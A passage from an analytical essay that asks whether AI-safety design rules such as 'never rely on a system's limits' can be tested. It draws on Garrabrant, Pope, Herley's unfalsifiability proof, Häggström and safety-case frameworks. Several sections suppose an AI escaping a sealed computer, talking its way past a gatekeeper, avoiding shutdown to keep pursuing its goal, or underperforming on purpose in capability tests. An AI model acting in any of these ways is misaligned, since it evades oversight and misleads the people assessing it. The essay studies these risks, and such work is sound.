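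*Optimization Amplifies* (2018), by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gives an example with no attacker. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 will exceed 4 about once in 32,000 draws. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing beyond 4 in either direction.) In a million draws, about 32 numbers will exceed 4, so the largest almost certainly will. Picking the largest number makes a rare event nearly certain, even though nobody was trying to get a number above 4.

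His other example concerns small errors in the objective. If you draw ten numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will usually be near one end or the other, with only about a 51% chance of being at the upper end. With a million draws, it will almost certainly be near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the target is 0.501 instead, it will almost certainly be near 0. Changing the objective by 0.002 barely affects a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one. This example bears more directly on AI than the password does, since developers are likely to specify aims that are slightly wrong. Garrabrant wants developers to understand their systems about as well as engineers understand rockets. He doesn't conclude that they must be certain of safety, which he calls "an impossibly high standard".

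Soares also denies that he is warning about hostile AI. In his talk he imagines code with a dozen weaknesses, none serious in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker could find all twelve and chain them together. He argues that an AI searching for the best way to reach a goal could have a similar effect without meaning to attack anything, because objectives often reach their highest values in extreme situations that programmers never pictured.

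His example was a real experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The algorithm left the chip's capacitor unused and turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up the signal from the test device and played it back. The program was only hill climbing in a small space of solutions, and it had no motive. The experiment is good evidence that search can find solutions its designers didn't imagine, but much weaker evidence that such solutions will be catastrophic, since this one was just a useless circuit.

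These examples extend the design rule beyond deliberate attacks. Designers still need assumptions about what the system is like, because an AI can be highly capable without searching for the most extreme way to achieve one fixed objective. In a discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), a reader summarised Yudkowsky as holding that developers should never build powerful adversarial optimisers because doing so is always silly. Another participant expected developers to build something else anyway, because an AI that ruthlessly pursued a simple goal would keep violating common sense and so be useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. A useful AI would probably be uncertain about what people want, so it would have reason to avoid extreme outcomes, which tend to be good according to only a few of the goals it might be considering.

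If that is right, great ability won't always come with the kind of search that Garrabrant and Soares describe. But that claim is a prediction about which systems developers will build and how those systems will behave under pressure, and a designer who relies on it has to defend it as a prediction.

### Is training an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who estimated the chance of doom at around 5%, rejected the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that most fields are not like computer security, and that machine learning has so many strange results that intuitions from any older field are likely to mislead. More specifically, he argued that when developers train an AI to have good values, there is usually no intelligence looking for flaws in their method.

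Pope argues that a security measure blocking 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the other 1%. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't deteriorate like this, because gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution.

Pope is right that the 1% stays at 1%, but whether that is close to a solution depends on the stakes and the number of attempts. If developers train 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. One bad system may be manageable if the other 99 can help stop it, and disastrous if it can overpower them. So the importance of his 1% depends on an assumption about ability, even though his argument is about motive.

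Pope also doubts that training a network on an objective makes the network want to maximise it. Physical forces move water in ways that reduce its gravitational potential energy, but water doesn't dig out lake beds so that it can sink further. He thinks language models are similar. Developers train them to predict text, but the models don't look for ways to make text easier to predict. If he is right, Garrabrant's examples apply to the training process, which searches for a high score, and may not apply to the network it produces.

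One reader objected that the point of artificial intelligence is the intelligence, so something in the system will be thinking about the safety measures. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think, though he agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that developers who created one would need a security mindset. The reader accepted that training is neutral and described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the chosen data and scoring rule. But the reader thought that most choices of data and scoring rule would produce a misaligned AI, and that developers therefore need the security mindset earlier, when making those choices.

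By this point the two agreed about when an adversary exists but disagreed about how often training produces one. Pope thought that developers had made enormous progress in getting models to generalise as intended, while the reader thought that aligned AI was a narrow target. The comparison with computer security can't settle this because it doesn't show how narrow the target is. Pope also observed that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself, that is, it doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its own rules. This was limited evidence, because in 2023 ChatGPT was a chatbot with few opportunities to act on any aims it had.

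The dispute has continued in much the same form. Barnett and colleagues complained in 2025 of "vague theoretical arguments" in place of evidence. Their opponents often cite Soares's 2017 argument that "sufficiently optimized objectives tend to converge on adversarial instrumental strategies". For almost any goal, an AI will do better if it has more resources and stays switched on. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy milk chooses the safer road, even though it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch the milk if it's dead.

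This is the best argument for inferring an AI's conduct from its ability without assuming malice. It still assumes an AI that pursues a goal effectively, which Pope disputes for trained networks. The word "sufficiently" also makes it a claim about motive that applies only above some threshold of intelligence. One defender argues that the same dynamics are obvious in markets, games and biology, and that they predict little about current AI systems because those systems aren't very powerful. That may be true, but it again means the decisive evidence would have to come from systems above an unstated threshold.

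### Where a worst case can stop

Arbital explains why security is harder than ordinary engineering in terms of what each has to establish. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up. A security engineer has to establish something with this form:

> There is a design D that survives every attack within the attacker's reach.

Designers can limit the assumed ability to a number of guesses, bits or hours, or they can set no limit, as in the Omni Test. A design that withstands the chosen level of ability usually withstands lower levels too, just as a password that withstands a trillion guesses also withstands a million.

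Motives can't be ranked in this way. The threat of a shutdown may restrain an AI that wants to keep running, but an AI that wants to be switched off has a reason to misbehave until somebody does it. Neither motive is a stronger version of the other, and a design that handles one may fail with the other. If designers always assumed the worst motive, that an AI wants whatever people most want to avoid, they would have to rule out every system, since any ability that is useful to people could also be used against them.

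Designers can still assume hostility for a limited purpose if they also put a bound on ability, as Yudkowsky does in planning fallbacks. For the first line of defence, the design rule can require designers to check a system's aims instead of taking them for granted. How likely training is to produce bad aims remains a question of fact, and anyone who asserts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would turn on its makers is still making a forecast.

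## Whether a design rule can be tested

A forecast is wrong if the predicted event doesn't happen, but it is less obvious what would make advice wrong. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called statements such as "If you want to make the hut habitable, you must heat it" technical norms. Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, quote him as saying it was "not clear to me" whether such norms could be true or false.

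A technical norm names both an action and a goal, as in "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it." Unlike the bare order "Heat the hut!", it can be true or false, because whether people can reach the goal without the action is a question of fact. Niiniluoto's *The Aim and Structure of Applied Research* (1993) counts the norm as true if and only if heating the hut is necessary for making it habitable. If thick straw walls would do instead, the norm is false, and anyone could show this by building a hut with such walls and living in it through a winter without heating.

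The general form is:

> Anyone who wants A, and takes themselves to be in situation B, ought to do X.

This is true if X is a necessary cause of A in situation B. Niiniluoto also allowed weaker advice. It is rational to do X if X is only a sufficient cause of A, and profitable to do X if X merely makes A probable.

The philosopher Mario Bunge took a similar view of engineering in *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* (1999), arguing that every technological rule rests on a scientific law, unlike the rules of thumb of a craft. Any law with a practical use supports two rules, one about what to do to reach a goal and one about what not to do to avoid some effect. Niiniluoto borrows an example from Bunge's earlier work in which iron stops being magnetic above 770°C, so anyone who wants to demagnetise iron should heat it beyond that temperature, and anyone who wants to keep a magnet should not.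 If somebody found iron that stayed magnetic at 800°C, both rules would lose their support.

The design rule is advice about what not to do. With its goal and situation filled in, it becomes:

If you want a system that never causes a catastrophe, and you cannot be confident of any limit on its abilities, its safety should not depend on such a limit.

On Niiniluoto's account, the design rule is true only if avoiding catastrophe in that situation requires not depending on limits. He agrees with the defenders in part, because he holds that technical norms do not describe what is, was or will be. But he also holds that they are true or false and that experiments can support them, so a defender who gives up the prediction still has to defend a causal claim.

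### How strict is "necessary"?

Zwart and colleagues make the truth condition precise by defining a necessary means. An action is a necessary means to a goal if at least one course of action can reach the goal and every course that can reach it includes the action. They note that by this standard engineers' technical norms are "almost always false", because there is nearly always another way to do the job.

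The design rule has the same problem. Suppose an AI on a sealed computer never becomes capable of getting out, and nothing bad ever happens. Its designers had no good reason to be confident, but they avoided a catastrophe without following the rule, so the rule, read strictly, is false.

If no design avoids catastrophe, nothing is a necessary means to avoiding it. The rule can therefore be true only if designers can find something better than a measure that depends on the AI's limits.

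Zwart and colleagues suggest adding "normally" to bring their account closer to practice. Someone who wants a habitable hut should normally heat it, and a few exceptions, such as straw huts, don't make that false. This suits the design rule better, but somebody has to decide which situations are normal. If the defender may call every counterexample abnormal, "normally" makes the rule untestable in the same way that "sufficiently" does.

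When experts recommend different policies, Niiniluoto looks for differences in their goals, their beliefs about the present situation and their beliefs about causes. Barnett and colleagues share Yudkowsky's goal of human survival, but they disagree with him about causes, such as what training produces, and about whether engineers will have time to correct faults. Research can in principle settle both questions. In a note, Niiniluoto adds that people may also differ in the criterion they use to choose between options. One example is minimax, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A worst-case rule relies on a criterion of this kind, and no experiment can show that a designer ought to adopt that criterion.

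### Herley's proof

The design rule rests on a causal claim about what is necessary for safety. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, proved that no observation can refute a claim of that kind. He was writing about computer security, where people often justify a measure by saying that nobody is secure without it.

Let Y be the set of designs that avoid bad outcomes. Herley doesn't define a bad outcome, but assumes that people recognise one when it happens. A bad outcome shows them that a design is not in Y, but they can't conclude that a design is in Y because nothing bad has happened yet, since it still may. So nobody ever observes that a design belongs to Y, and Herley calls such a set untestable.

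Now let X be the set of designs that include some measure. To say that the measure is necessary for avoiding bad outcomes is to say:

> Every design in Y is also in X.

A counterexample would be a design that is in Y but not in X. Nobody can observe that a design is in Y, so no possible observation can refute the claim. This argument works for any measure, including a useless one.

Herley gives the example of his own password, six lower-case letters that he used at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. There are only about 309 million such passwords, and a program that tested a billion per second would try them all in a third of a second. His experience does not refute the claim that a secure password needs more than six characters, because an attacker may still guess his.

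Assuming that some designs are secure doesn't make it possible to test the claim that X is necessary for security. Suppose everyone agrees that random passwords of more than 40 characters are secure against guessing. If all of these passwords satisfy X, none of them is a counterexample. If some don't, the assumption contradicts the claim, but nobody has observed anything that shows which of the two is wrong. Deduction doesn't help either because, as Herley points out, nobody can derive a necessary condition for security from premises that don't already contain one.

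Claims of sufficiency are easier to refute. A single harmful outcome disproves the claim that a measure is enough to prevent harm. But someone who has found a sufficient measure can also call it necessary, and no observation will ever count against that second claim. If engineers one day build an AI that does not want to hurt people, and it causes no harm, they will have evidence that good aims are enough, but they will not have shown that a well-sealed computer would have failed.

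The claim behind the design rule is that every design that avoids catastrophe has safety that does not depend on the system being limited. A counterexample would be a design that does depend on those limits and never leads to catastrophe. If engineers run such a design for ten years without trouble, a believer in the rule can reply that the trouble may start in the eleventh. Even if somebody specifies the unstated capability threshold c*, the claim about outcomes stays irrefutable until they also specify a time period.

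The proof applies only while a system could still do harm later, and some systems are permanently shut down. If engineers run a sealed AI for a year, erase every copy and find that it did no harm, they have observed everything it will ever do. That system refutes the claim that every limit-dependent design leads to catastrophe. Few defenders of the design rule would object, because few of them believe a claim that strong. They would say that the engineers were lucky and that the system could have escaped.

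### Will, can and should

Herley considers what might replace the claim that you aren't secure without X. In the general form he gives, if certain conditions hold and you don't do X, then something follows. The defender has to say what follows.

One option is to claim that a bad outcome *will* happen. Without a deadline, such a claim can come true but can never be proved false. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has this form, as does the critic's forecast of collapse in Yudkowsky's story of the Ponzi scheme. The critic could improve the forecast by using the scheme's accounts to work out when the payments due will exceed the money coming in. A date or a rate would improve a forecast about AI in the same way.

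Another option is to claim that a bad outcome *can* happen. Let K be the set of designs for which bad outcomes are impossible. Every design in K is also in Y, because impossible outcomes don't happen. But K is as untestable as Y, because nobody can observe that an outcome is impossible. A mathematical proof that a design belongs to K would show that the design is sufficient, but not whether other designs would be too. Herley adds that "without X, a bad outcome can occur" is a tautology, because it means only that anything X has not made impossible can happen.

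The Omni Test uses "can" in this way. An omnipotent AI could by definition get past any measure that relies on its weakness, so a design that rests on such a measure fails if the AI's aims are bad. No experiment could overturn that conclusion, and it doesn't show whether a real system will ever be in that position. Authors in computer security often assume that attackers who can do something will do it. Herley quotes a textbook's claim that attackers "can (and will)" use any means available. People usually defend this assumption by pointing out that many attacks on computers cost almost nothing to attempt. For AI, the corresponding assumption is that a system able to defeat a measure would also try, which is a claim about motive and needs its own evidence.

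The remaining option is to say that designers *should* do X without stating the consequence. Herley writes that relabelling a claim as a recommendation "is simply to make no claim at all". He found that the US Department of Homeland Security's emergency-response team called its password advice "tips", and that a well-known web-security project called its advice "best practices". Neither gave evidence that people who followed the advice fared better. Herley and van Oorschot similarly argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that calling a claim a principle or a rule of thumb doesn't remove the need for evidence.

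Defenders of threshold claims use this last defense when they say they are offering a design rule instead of a forecast. In the conversation about the overnight run, Yudkowsky's advice didn't depend on any estimate of how fast the AI would improve. But if a programmer asks why anyone should follow the advice, the answer is again a claim about what will or can go wrong otherwise. Yudkowsky did give such reasons, and calling his conclusion a rule protects it from refutation only by shifting the dispute to them.

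The conditions in Herley's formula can also make a claim hard to test. He gives the example of a measure called necessary "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", and writes that this condition is so elastic that nobody can ever show convincingly that it has been met. If a system without the measure survives an attack, people can still say the attacker wasn't motivated enough. He later said in a comment on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier that progress is hard if this phrase may outweigh the lack of any visible benefit. "Sufficiently intelligent" is elastic in the same way, whether it appears in a forecast or in the condition of a design rule.

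Defenders could also stop claiming that the rule is necessary and say only that following it makes systems safer. Herley thinks this claim is often irrefutable too, because people can explain away a finding of no difference. For example, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may ignore one weakness because another is easier to exploit. And if only one user in a million suffers a certain attack each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit. The lifeboat explanation is a good one, since lifeboats do save lives, but anyone who gives it should also be willing to say how many more people survive when ships with lifeboats sink.

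### What one attack can refute

To prove that a system is secure, cryptographers have to make assumptions about the attacker. Some concern what the attacker cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. Others concern what the attacker can do, such as read the file of hashed passwords. Herley noticed that defenders learn from experience only when an assumption of the first kind is wrong, because a successful attack shows them the mistake. If attackers are in fact unable to read the password file, defenders see only that nobody has read it, and they suppose that nobody has tried yet.

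People work out which defences are enough from assumptions about what the attacker cannot do, and which defences they need from assumptions about what the attacker can do. Herley therefore expects errors about which defences are needed to last longer than errors about which are enough.

The design rule discards assumptions that observation could correct. Without the rule, a designer might argue that a system is safe because it cannot persuade its gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper would prove the designer wrong by releasing the system once. A designer who follows the rule assumes instead that the system might be able to persuade anybody. If that assumption is false, no number of gatekeepers refusing to release the system will show it. This makes the rule less useful than the assumption it replaces for learning about AI systems.

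Defenders can answer that the test that refutes a premise may itself be the catastrophe. When a thief guesses a password, one person loses an account and everybody else can learn from it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what a powerful hostile AI would do, nobody would be left to correct the mistake after the AI defeated a measure it was assumed unable to defeat. Designers would then have good reason to give up that assumption, even though it is easy to refute, because they need a design that still works when its premises fail.

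That answer is persuasive for a final test with a real system and real stakes. But engineers can test many assumptions about what an AI system can't do in trials with lower stakes, as Yudkowsky did in his first game, which had only $10 at stake. They could give the system a gatekeeper whose key opens nothing. If the system obtains the key, they have refuted the assumption that it couldn't. If it doesn't, they have learned less, because it may have recognised the trial or may improve later. Such trials can therefore expose false assumptions, but they can't prove that the remaining ones are true. The defenders' answer is strongest for those remaining assumptions, but it doesn't justify skipping the trials.

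### Measures that pile up

Herley expects security measures to accumulate, because a new attack, even an imagined one, can justify adding a measure, while no observation can justify removing one. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, recognised the pattern in airports, where it is easier to demand that everybody take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't, and in cryptography, where it is easier to add four more rounds of scrambling to a cipher than to remove them.

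The measures are also hard to rank. If two measures rest on different untestable assumptions, people can only ask which assumption seems more plausible. For example, it is hard to say whether not writing passwords down matters more than changing them regularly. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer-security experts who differed greatly over which advice mattered most. Designers of AI systems would face the same problem if they could afford a better detector or a better Faraday cage but not both.

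The measures may even conflict. If every measure on a list is necessary, any safe design satisfies all of them, so the list is consistent wherever a safe design exists. But if people mistake sufficient measures for necessary ones, there may be no design that satisfies the whole list. Herley gives an example from his earlier work with Florêncio and van Oorschot. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from exposing another. Somebody with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise about 4,525 bits, the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of π. The passwords account for 4,000 bits, and the other 525 are needed to remember which password belongs to which account, since 100 passwords can be matched to 100 accounts in about 2^525 ways. Hardly anyone can do this, so it can't be necessary for everyone who stays safe.

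Herley warns that people overlook such conflicts because they assume that whatever is necessary must be possible. Threshold claims lead to such a conflict if designers turn both the claims about motive and the claims about ability into rules. Safety has to depend on the AI being either unable or unwilling to cause harm, and no design can follow rules that forbid relying on either.

Schneier thought Herley's pessimism was mostly, but not entirely, justified. He wrote that people can compare the cost-effectiveness of measures, although doing so is "more of an art than a science". A reader of his blog gave an example of a measure that companies did drop. When self-spreading worms were common, companies patched certain flaws almost overnight. As criminals turned to making money and worms became rare, companies went back to patching such flaws on their ordinary schedule.

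Herley and van Oorschot supply better evidence against a strict ratchet. In the late 1970s, Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, expecting this to push people towards random-looking strings. Organisations enforced the advice for three decades, but hardly anyone checked whether it had that effect, partly because computers stored only hashes of the passwords. When researchers did check, it did not. Others found that when people were made to change their passwords, an attacker who knew an old password could easily guess many of the new ones.

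None of this refuted the claim that such measures are necessary, and Herley proved that nothing could. The researchers refuted the reasons people had given for the measures, which was enough to make the measures look bad. Defenders of the design rule have also given reasons, and some of those could be refuted the same way.

### Is falsification the right standard?

In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to the philosopher Karl Popper's standard that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. They consider it outdated, and cite Thomas Kuhn's 1962 argument that scientists think with model cases more than with separate logical statements. In their view, researchers in many fields explain events by finding the mechanisms behind them, and support these explanations with "structured observation", which includes case studies as well as experiments. For example,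 meteorologists study hurricanes and palaeontologists study the extinction of the dinosaurs without reproducing either.

In answer to Herley and van Oorschot, they reject the idea that refuting evidence is always definitive. They argue that this would require a precise statement in a suitable formal system, and useful statements in biology and sociology are rarely like that. This is a fair objection to the half of Herley's asymmetry which says that observation can show a measure to be insecure. If an AI talks its way past a gatekeeper, the designers may say that the gatekeeper was tired or hadn't followed instructions, and so keep their assumption that the AI cannot defeat the measure *when staff carry it out properly*. They can repeat the excuse after each failure, much as their opponents can say, each time the measure holds, that the AI was not intelligent enough.

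The objection doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the fact that nobody observes membership of Y. Herley says he needn't decide whether falsifiability separates science from everything else. Herley and van Oorschot don't treat Popper's criterion as final either, and recall that Popper once denied that Darwinism was a testable theory but later changed his mind.

If Spring and colleagues are right, though, less follows from the proof. A claim that no single observation can refute may still gain or lose support as people learn about mechanisms. For example, the evolved circuit that picked up a radio signal and the machine that leaked its password through the timing of its answers show how a search can use a route the designers hadn't thought of. Such evidence can also favour limits. An engineer who counts the bits that leave a device understands why it can't transmit a long message. Under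 the looser standard, neither side can win by pointing to the form of the other's claim, so both have to argue about particular mechanisms.

### What a successful attack proves

Carrying out an attack once confirms the claim that an attacker *can* do it, although no observation can refute such a claim. Defenders of the design rule sometimes cite this in reply to Herley, since it means that observation can decisively support one of their premises.

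A successful attack can support a design rule, but it may support less than the rule's defenders want. Herley and van Oorschot complain that researchers who publish an attack often don't say which belief it was meant to test. A working attack doesn't by itself show whether everyone should adopt a countermeasure, or only some people, or only in some circumstances. For example, Yudkowsky's success in his first game didn't establish that safe designs must do without gatekeepers.

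An attack is more informative if it overturns a belief about a whole class of defences. Programmers used to assume that they could prevent malicious behaviour by stopping attackers from inserting malicious code. Then researchers found that an attacker could produce the same behaviour by stringing together pieces of a program's own code. Herley and van Oorschot also describe an attack on SSH, a system for logging in to distant computers. Cryptographers had proved a version of SSH secure, but other researchers broke it by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching how the receiving computer reported errors. The proof relied on a model that left out the differences between those reports.

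These cases support the premise that designers cannot be confident of an upper bound on what an attacker will do. In both, competent people had stated a limit, and someone got around it in a way their model didn't cover. But successful attacks attract more attention than limits that hold for decades, so a list of such cases shows that confident experts are sometimes wrong, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to record limits in advance and count how many fail.

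### A rule that could fail a test

Herley's own solution is for a measure's defender to name the conditions under which people who have it should fare visibly better than people who do not. If those conditions arise and both groups fare equally well, the defender accepts that the measure does not help there. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. Herley says that stating such conditions is the same as describing the evidence that would prove the defender's claim wrong.

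This requires people to state their assumptions explicitly, which everyone in the dispute recommends, including Spring and colleagues and Herley and van Oorschot. The weakest version of the design rule requires nothing more. The advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Herley and van Oorschot mention a workshop whose organisers tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses, with almost no success, because enforcing the requirement would have left the workshop without papers.

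For the design rule, the conditions have to include a measured level of capability, a period and a definite kind of failure. Let T be a test of capability that doesn't consist in defeating the safety measure, and let b be a score on it. A repaired version of the causal claim might run:

> In 30-day trials with systems that score above b on T, designs that rely on the system scoring below b will have failure F at least four times as often as designs that do not.

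The advice that goes with it is:

> If the goal is fewer failures of type F over such a period, and the system may score above b on T, its first line of defence should not depend on its score staying below b.

F should be harmless, such as the system obtaining a key that opens nothing. The two groups of designs need similar tasks, and someone other than their builders should decide before the trials which designs depend on the limit. Suppose the defender predicts failures in 20% of trials with limit-dependent designs and in at most 5% of trials with the others, and engineers run 100 trials with each group. A result of 20 failures in the first group and 15 in the second would refute the prediction, because if the second group's true rate were 5%, the chance of 15 or more failures would be less than one in 7,000.

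Limit-dependent designs would not necessarily do worse in such a trial, because the limit that designers name may not be the one that matters. A system could score above b and still be unable to get the key, in which case neither group would fail and the defender's warning would be unnecessary at that level. The recommended designs could also fail just as often as the limit-dependent ones, if they depended on limits that nobody had noticed. The trial would test whether the recommended designs are as independent of limits as their builders believe, much as later research on passwords tested whether capitals and digits made them hard to guess.

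The premise about confidence is easier to test and doesn't require a dangerous trial. Before a new system is ready, its developers could write down upper bounds for its scores on a range of tests, each with 90% confidence. If the system exceeds about 10 bounds out of 100, the developers' confidence was about right, and the case for the design rule is weaker for those abilities. If it exceeds 40, they were overconfident, and the case is much stronger.

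A trial's result may not hold under other conditions. Spring and colleagues give the example of a device that shows people how strong their new password is. People who saw it in a laboratory chose better passwords, but it made no discernible difference in a longer study of accounts that mattered little to them. An AI system may likewise behave differently when the key gives it real access, so a trial's result should count for less the more real use differs from the trial.

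The repaired rule also applies only to the capability levels engineers can reach in trials. This repair can't work for the Omni Test, because no engineer will ever have an omnipotent system to put in either group. A defender can extend the rule beyond b by arguing that the same mechanisms will operate in more capable systems. That may be a good argument, but if it is wrong, engineers won't find out from trials below b.

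## Doubting that a system is safe and asserting that it is dangerous

Defenders of threshold claims can avoid much of this testing by claiming only that nobody has good grounds for being confident that the AI is safe. They then don't have to predict that an AI will escape, or that designs which depend on limits will fail more often. This position best fits the words "we forecast nothing", because the speaker is only judging somebody else's argument.

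In a LessWrong discussion around 2023, a commenter explained the difference with two imagined conversations about software. In the first, a reviewer tells a programmer that a program has a particular vulnerability, and the programmer finds this oddly specific and asks for a demonstration. In the second, the programmer claims to be more than 99.99999% sure that the program has no critical vulnerability. The reviewer hasn't seen the code and can't identify a flaw, but thinks people easily underestimate how their defences could fail under attack. The reviewer may give examples of possible flaws without expecting any of them to be the real one. The commenter thought the reviewer should have to demonstrate a flaw when alleging a specific one, but not when only doubting the programmer's near-certainty.

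The doubting reviewer may still expect the program to be safe. The programmer puts the chance of a critical flaw below one in ten million. A reviewer who puts it at 1% disagrees by a factor of more than 100,000 but still thinks a flaw is unlikely.

The reviewer is still making a claim about the world, that programmers with this kind of evidence are wrong more than once in ten million times. Suppose 1,000 programmers each claim the same confidence about a different program. If their confidence is justified, the chance that even one program has a critical flaw is about 1 in 10,000, so a single flaw would be strong evidence for the reviewer. If the reviewer's figure of 1% is right, the chance that all 1,000 programs are sound is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence against that figure. Because of Herley's asymmetry, however, people could observe only that no flaw had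 been found so far. A clean record would not refute a reviewer who gives no figure and says only that the programmers are too confident, because we would expect one even if the true rate were one in a million, ten times what the programmers claimed.

This position supports weaker conclusions than its defenders sometimes want. It is a reason to question a developer's 99.99999% confidence that an AI is safe, but not necessarily 95% confidence. It also doesn't imply that a flaw exists. As the commenter pointed out, supposing that some vulnerability exists is very different from supposing that a particular vulnerability exists, and doubting that there are none is weaker than supposing either.

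When people use illustrations, they easily shift between doubting that a system is safe and asserting that it is dangerous. Someone who doubts that a sealed computer is secure may suggest that the AI could talk its way out and, if the designers remove the text channel, that it could exploit a hardware flaw. That is fair as long as the person is only expressing doubt. But if the designers can rule out the ten best suggestions, they have earned some confidence, and the doubter should lower their estimate of the risk. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would escape from any sealed computer" is a much stronger claim than any of these doubts, and showing that designers are overconfident cannot establish it.

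### The demand for a working demonstration

Another participant in the discussion thought that LessWrong had completely misunderstood the security mindset. According to this participant, the attitude of people who actually work in computer security is "POC || GTFO", a rude slogan meaning that anyone who alleges a flaw should either show a working exploit (a proof of concept) or leave. Countless things might be wrong with a system, so someone who worries about one of them without an example has almost certainly singled it out for no good reason.

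A demonstration also shows how serious a flaw is. A defender of the slogan compared Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, with Meltdown, a weakness in processors. Rowhammer caused little panic because the demonstrations were slow and hard to carry out. People worried much more about Meltdown because its discoverers could show it reading passwords from another program. The defender believed that Intel took Meltdown seriously only because of demonstrations like that.

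Others gave examples of security professionals who hadn't waited for a demonstrated attack. When Firefox crashes in ways that suggest memory corruption, Mozilla's developers presume that an attacker could exploit at least some of the underlying bugs with enough effort, and they fix them. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers, when the demonstration available to them was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 × 5.

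A good answer to the Mozilla example is that security researchers have built tens of thousands of serious attacks out of very similar bugs, so the developers have plenty of evidence about crashes of this kind, even without a demonstration for each one. The doubting reviewer has similar support, because people have often claimed that their software had no vulnerabilities and soon turned out to be wrong, and wealthy companies with large teams of engineers still issue security fixes every month. One participant argued that doubts about AI's safety lacked this support because AI had no such history, though they might have it in fifty years.

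The example of quantum computers is harder to dismiss, because they had no history of breaking codes either. Cryptographers worried that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break codes then in wide use, which is also a threshold claim. They had good reason to believe it because the mathematician Peter Shor had published a method of factoring large numbers on such a machine, and they could use his method to estimate how large the machine had to be. A threshold claim can therefore deserve belief without a full demonstration or a record of failures, if somebody can explain the mechanism and calculate the threshold. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how intelligent an AI must be to talk its way past a gatekeeper.

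Some participants replied that waiting for years of experience with hostile AGIs before worrying about them would be a bad plan. They also thought that software, rocket navigation, prisons and even child-rearing offered ample examples of unforeseen errors. Such examples are enough to cast doubt on 99.99999% confidence in almost anything complicated, but they are a poor guide to how often AI developers will be wrong.

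### Demanding proof from one side only

Critics who ask for a demonstration of danger often assume a system is safe until they get one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued against this in 2017. He accepted Popper's asymmetry in the textbook case, where one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans refutes the claim that a non-white swan exists. He objected to people who see a similar asymmetry between any two competing hypotheses and use it to put the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike.

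Häggström's example was a pair of hypotheses about superintelligence. Under the first, it is so hard to achieve that human technology will not get there by 2100, except by extreme luck. Under the second, it is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. He reported that two colleagues at a seminar in Gothenburg had treated the first hypothesis as correct until somebody builds a superintelligence, and had dismissed all other evidence as showing "mere logical possibility". He then imagined an opponent who makes the reverse demand, arguing that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some provable obstacle, and that we should assume superintelligence is easy until somebody demonstrates that obstacle. Häggström thought both demands equally arbitrary and wanted people to weigh the evidence for the two hypotheses on the same terms.

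His argument works well for threshold claims. No finite series of tests can refute a threshold claim or its denial, which says that for any level, however high, some system at or above it fails to defeat the safety measure. If irrefutability were a reason to reject the claim, it would be an equally good reason to reject the denial, but one of the two must be true.

It works less well for predictions about a single system. Under Herley's asymmetry, "This AI will never cause a catastrophe" is easier to refute than the opposite prediction, but that doesn't make the claim of safety more likely to be true.

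Two hypotheses can be weighed on the same terms and still get different probabilities. One of Häggström's opponents compared the fear of AI to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the chance of this was small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. The physicists Giddings and Mangano had pointed out, among other things, that dense stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays for a very long time. So people who are confident that something is safe can sometimes justify their confidence to somebody who only doubts it.

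Häggström's objection applies to anyone who infers that an AI is safe because nobody has demonstrated the danger, or that it is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. It doesn't apply to Barnett and colleagues, who asked for testable consequences and offered evidence for their own side.

### Arguments from inability

AI developers have since begun to publish reasons for their confidence that their systems are safe, and many of these reasons depend on limits to what the systems can do. An inability argument concludes that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors listed this as one of four kinds of argument that developers could use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The other three are that outside controls would stop the system from causing the harm, that the system could be trusted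 not to cause it, and, for very powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judged the system safe.

To make an inability argument, developers identify the abilities a system would need to cause the harm, test it on tasks that require them, and infer from its failures that it lacks them. The inference is unreliable if the system did badly on purpose, or if its users later give it better tools or more time than the testers did. The tests can also be too easy. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, the model did so well that the results set no upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fit the trend from earlier models and because of some further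 evidence from Anthropic.

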